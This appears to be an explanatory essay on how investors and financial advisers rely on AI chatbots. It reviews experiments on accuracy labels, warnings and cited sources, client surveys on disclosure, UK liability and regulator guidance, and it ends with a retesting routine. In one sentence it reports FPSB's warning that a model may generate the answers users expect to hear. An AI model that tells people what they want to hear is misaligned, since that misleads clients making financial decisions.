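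Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system. A low score always meant a poor system, but a third of the poor systems had high scores, much as a real product might do well on a published test and badly with clients. The value of a high score depended on how many of the ten systems were poor, which the researchers did not say.

| Poor systems among the ten | Chance that a high-scoring system was good | How often a high-scoring system was right, on average | Extra correct decisions per ten, compared with no labels |
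|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 in 8 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 in 3 | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 in 4 | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The labels improved decisions in the first two cases because people chose better systems. The labels did not change how often people used AI. With nine poor systems, even choosing a high-scoring system was a mistake for most participants, because people usually get 50% to 60% of such decisions right on their own.

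Another 30 people saw enough information to identify the one good system with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, and got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. They may have been overconfident or wanted to decide for themselves. It was also easier for labels to help in this experiment than it would be in real life, because few products on sale perform worse than chance.

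Other studies of telling people how accurate an AI is are less encouraging. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a loan-prediction experiment by He and colleagues in which the AI's stated accuracy had no significant effect on how much people relied on it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% of questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing its answers, so they apparently ignored a lot of good advice. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate. Judging by its statistics, that study had only about 27 participants.

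Accuracy figures seem most useful to clients for choosing between chatbots. The figures would need to come from tests of the version the client is using, on questions like her own.

### Warnings, sources and second thoughts

Many chatbots tell users to check their answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a warning with two other ways of helping people judge AI advice. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change it. The researchers chose the advice so that it was wrong about as often as right.

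One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a reminder at the end to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw it with the model's most uncertain words in red or pink. A fourth got the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

All three remedies reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but mostly by making people follow less advice, good or bad. Only the simple reminder made people better at telling good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Even on those questions, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1% with advice. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it.

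General caution can do harm when most of the advice is good. The client in the earlier table followed 70 of 80 good recommendations and 15 of 20 bad ones, making 25 errors. Suppose a warning leads her to reject a fifth of the recommendations she would have followed. She avoids 3 bad ones but also rejects 14 good ones, which raises her errors to 36. The same warning would help her if the chatbot were usually wrong.

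Cited sources can make bad advice harder to reject, because they make all advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they were more likely to adopt correct advice (77%, compared with 34% otherwise). But they were also much less likely to resist wrong advice when their own answer had been right (35%, compared with 92%). The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have seen support because they already believed it. Still, a client who only checks that a source exists, or skims it for agreement, may not find out whether the advice is sound.

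More explanation doesn't always help people find mistakes. The FCA tested ways of explaining AI-assisted credit decisions to consumers. Listing the data the system had used made it harder for people to spot wrong data but easier to challenge faulty reasoning, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*.

The most promising result comes from *Adjust for Trust* (2025), in which a chatbot gave reasons for its answer to people who trusted it little and reasons against it to people who trusted it a lot. Under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4% among the distrustful, and over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4% among the trusting. Each version had only 30 participants, the questions were not about money, and the method depended on knowing how much each person trusted the chatbot. A human adviser could do something similar by giving an enthusiastic client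 the best argument against a chatbot's plan.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which prompts to stop and think reduced over-reliance, although people rated them less favourably. A company that chose its chatbot's features by customer satisfaction could easily drop these prompts.

### Do clients need to know that their adviser used AI?

In a survey of 1,000 Americans with at least $250,000 to invest, by the investment company Janus Henderson, nearly 80% said they would be upset if their adviser used AI without disclosing it. Rizzuto (2026), in *Investor Survey*, reports that nearly half disagreed that their adviser had discussed how the adviser uses AI. Only 33% said their adviser had done so, according to American Banker's *Clients put advisors on notice about sneaky AI use*. Some of the advisers who hadn't discussed it may not have been using AI.

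Clients' feelings depend on the task. InvestmentNews' *Survey shows that clients don't mind (disclosed) advisor AI use* (2026), a column reprinted from the advisers' site Kitces.com, gives these figures from the same survey:

| What the adviser uses AI for | Would feel good about it | Would be upset |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative tasks or educational material | 40% | 12–13% |
| Investment recommendations | 24% | 33% |
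| Automatic replies to texts or emails | 20% | 40% |

More people object to an automatic email than to an automatic investment recommendation. According to the column, this is because clients hire an adviser to deal with a person. That is plausible, but the survey had no question about their reasons.

It is less clear whether disclosure changes what clients do. In the German savings-bank experiment, customers followed a banker's advice about as often whether or not they knew that AI had contributed. This is compatible with the survey, because those customers either learned about the AI before deciding or never learned about it. Neither study shows what clients do when they discover months later that an adviser hid the use of AI.

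Telling clients about the use of AI may also cost the adviser money. FAnews describes research that found investors were often willing to pay less for a service when AI was involved. Leo Rydzewski, the CFP Board's general counsel, says that transparency builds trust (Rueda, 2026, *AI*), but many advisers remain hesitant to discuss their use of AI.

Clients arguably have a right to this information even if it never changes a decision. But to judge the advice, they need to know more than that AI was used. In the experiment with two funds, telling investors about a bank's financial interest made no detectable difference. Fabian Herweg, one of the researchers, said in a statement from the University of Bayreuth (2026) that transparency about AI was not enough, because what matters is the objectives built into the system and the economic interests behind it. An adviser could say which part of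 a plan came from a model, who checked it and whether the firm earns more if the client agrees. Nobody appears to have tested whether this fuller disclosure leads to better choices.

### Who answers for wrong advice?

Many people think the law protects them more than it does. In its July 2026 survey of young investors, the FCA found that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated. About 32% mistakenly expected compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme or the Financial Ombudsman Service if AI advice went wrong. The Ombudsman settles customers' complaints against financial firms, and the compensation scheme pays out when an authorised firm has failed, but neither covers general-purpose chatbots.

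| Source of the wrong advice | Who is responsible in the UK | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot such as ChatGPT | Mostly the user, since the FCA does not regulate general chatbots | No access to the Ombudsman or the compensation scheme |
| A bank's own chatbot, set up to give financial advice | The bank, because such a tool would probably fall within the FCA's remit | Complain to the bank, then normally to the Ombudsman |
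| An adviser who used AI | The adviser and the firm, as with any other advice | Complain to the firm, then normally to the Ombudsman |

The middle row is the least certain. A bank's chatbot that only explains what a pension is may not be giving advice in the legal sense, and a customer may not notice when it starts to. Clients are not protected in any of the rows merely because an investment lost money.

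The rules may change. In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills. According to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*, the review recommends that the FCA examine, within three to six months, how consumers use general-purpose models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. The six months would end in early January 2027. Two existing sets of rules would stay as they are: the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how both apply to AI that acts autonomously.

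Correcting people's beliefs about protection may not change their behaviour. In the FCA's survey, 86% understood that they should check the sources an AI refers to, but 38% thought it fine to invest based solely on its output, so at least 24% held both views. The survey didn't test whether people check more carefully after learning that they have no protection, so the argument for telling them is based on fairness and common sense.

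### What firms and planners are supposed to do

American rules also leave responsibility with the professional. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, explains in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that its existing rules on supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The report creates no new rules, but it suggests that firms consider testing a model's accuracy and reliability before using it and monitoring it afterwards. Monitoring may include saving prompts and answers, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check the output for errors and bias.

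The CFP Board's *Generative AI Ethics Guide* applies to individual planners, who remain responsible for their final work whatever tool they use. Its checklist tells them to check output for mistakes, omissions, bias and conflicts of interest. Before entering client information, they should protect the client's privacy, tell clients about their use of AI and confirm that the tool is reliable, for instance by testing it on sample data. They should also review updates to the tool and periodically re-evaluate its output. The guide urges particular caution with recommendations when planners can't examine the data and algorithms behind them, as is the case with nearly every commercial chatbot.

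FPSB issued similar guidance for planners in other countries in June 2026. InvestmentNews' *Global CFP body says using AI doesn’t change responsibility to clients* (2026) reports that planners should disclose their AI use, including its limits, risks and any extra cost, before the engagement begins if possible. Under the guidance, they must never put client data into publicly accessible tools. FPSB also warns that a model may generate the answers users expect to hear.

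These duties are sensible, but they come from professional judgement, not from trials. There is reason to be cautious about human review, since the German bankers who had the final say did not make the model's advice more accurate. The case for written records is stronger, because without them nobody can find out later which version made a mistake.

### When a client brings a chatbot's answer

Advisers can easily react badly when a client has consulted an AI, and some do. Meghaan Lurtz, who teaches the psychology of financial planning at Kansas State University, recommends on Kitces.com that advisers thank the client, listen, understand and "co-create" a plan. The adviser might say she is glad the client raised the idea, ask what appealed about it, and offer some context before suggesting that they test it together. Lurtz argues that a client who wanted to bypass the adviser could have acted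 alone, and that advisers should worry instead about clients who say nothing.

Lurtz supports this with her teaching experience and a comparison to doctors whose patients look up their symptoms. Neither shows that the method leads to better financial decisions, and a friendly conversation could end with the adviser agreeing to a bad idea.

The approach works better if the adviser also asks to see what the client typed. Suppose a chatbot has told a client to do a Roth conversion, which means paying tax on retirement savings now so that later withdrawals are tax-free. The client didn't mention that he is selling a rental property this year, which will push him into a higher tax bracket. If he and the adviser add that fact and ask again, the chatbot may recommend waiting. The client then learns something about writing prompts, and the adviser learns whether the question or the model was at fault.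 They wouldn't learn this if she just said "You can't trust what ChatGPT tells you", one of the defensive replies that Lurtz warns against.

The adviser should be as willing to find the chatbot right as wrong. She could write down her own recommendation before reading its answer, so she can't adjust her view afterwards without noticing. This precaution is reasonable, though no experiment described here has tested it with advisers.

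### Keeping an opinion of a tool up to date

An adviser who tested a chatbot in 2024 has an opinion about a product that has probably gone. She can replace it with a routine that takes perhaps an afternoon to set up:

1. Write about 50 cases based on questions clients really ask, with invented names and altered details.
2. Agree the acceptable answers with a colleague, and mark which mistakes would do serious harm.
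3. Decide in advance what score the tool needs for each use. Drafting a newsletter requires less accuracy than checking a pension transfer.
4. Run the cases and record the product, price plan, model version, date, settings and exact prompt with each answer.
5. Run the same cases again when the version changes, and every few months in any case, because a company can change a chatbot's hidden instructions without changing its name.

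This is less demanding than a fair comparison with human advisers, since the adviser only needs to know whether the tool is good enough for her own work. It follows FINRA's and the CFP Board's suggestions on testing and records. No study seems to have checked whether advisers who do it make better decisions. The need to retest is well supported, though, because newer models have scored both higher and lower than the ones they replaced.

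Suppose the tool answers 40 of the 50 cases correctly in June and 44 in December, having corrected six old mistakes and made two new ones. The improvement could easily be luck, because if the update made no difference, eight changed answers would still split six to two or more unevenly about 29% of the time. The two new mistakes may matter more than the higher total, especially if one concerns an irreversible decision.

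Even if the tool makes no dangerous mistakes in 50 test cases, its true rate of such mistakes could be as high as about 6%, so the adviser should keep checking every pension transfer herself.
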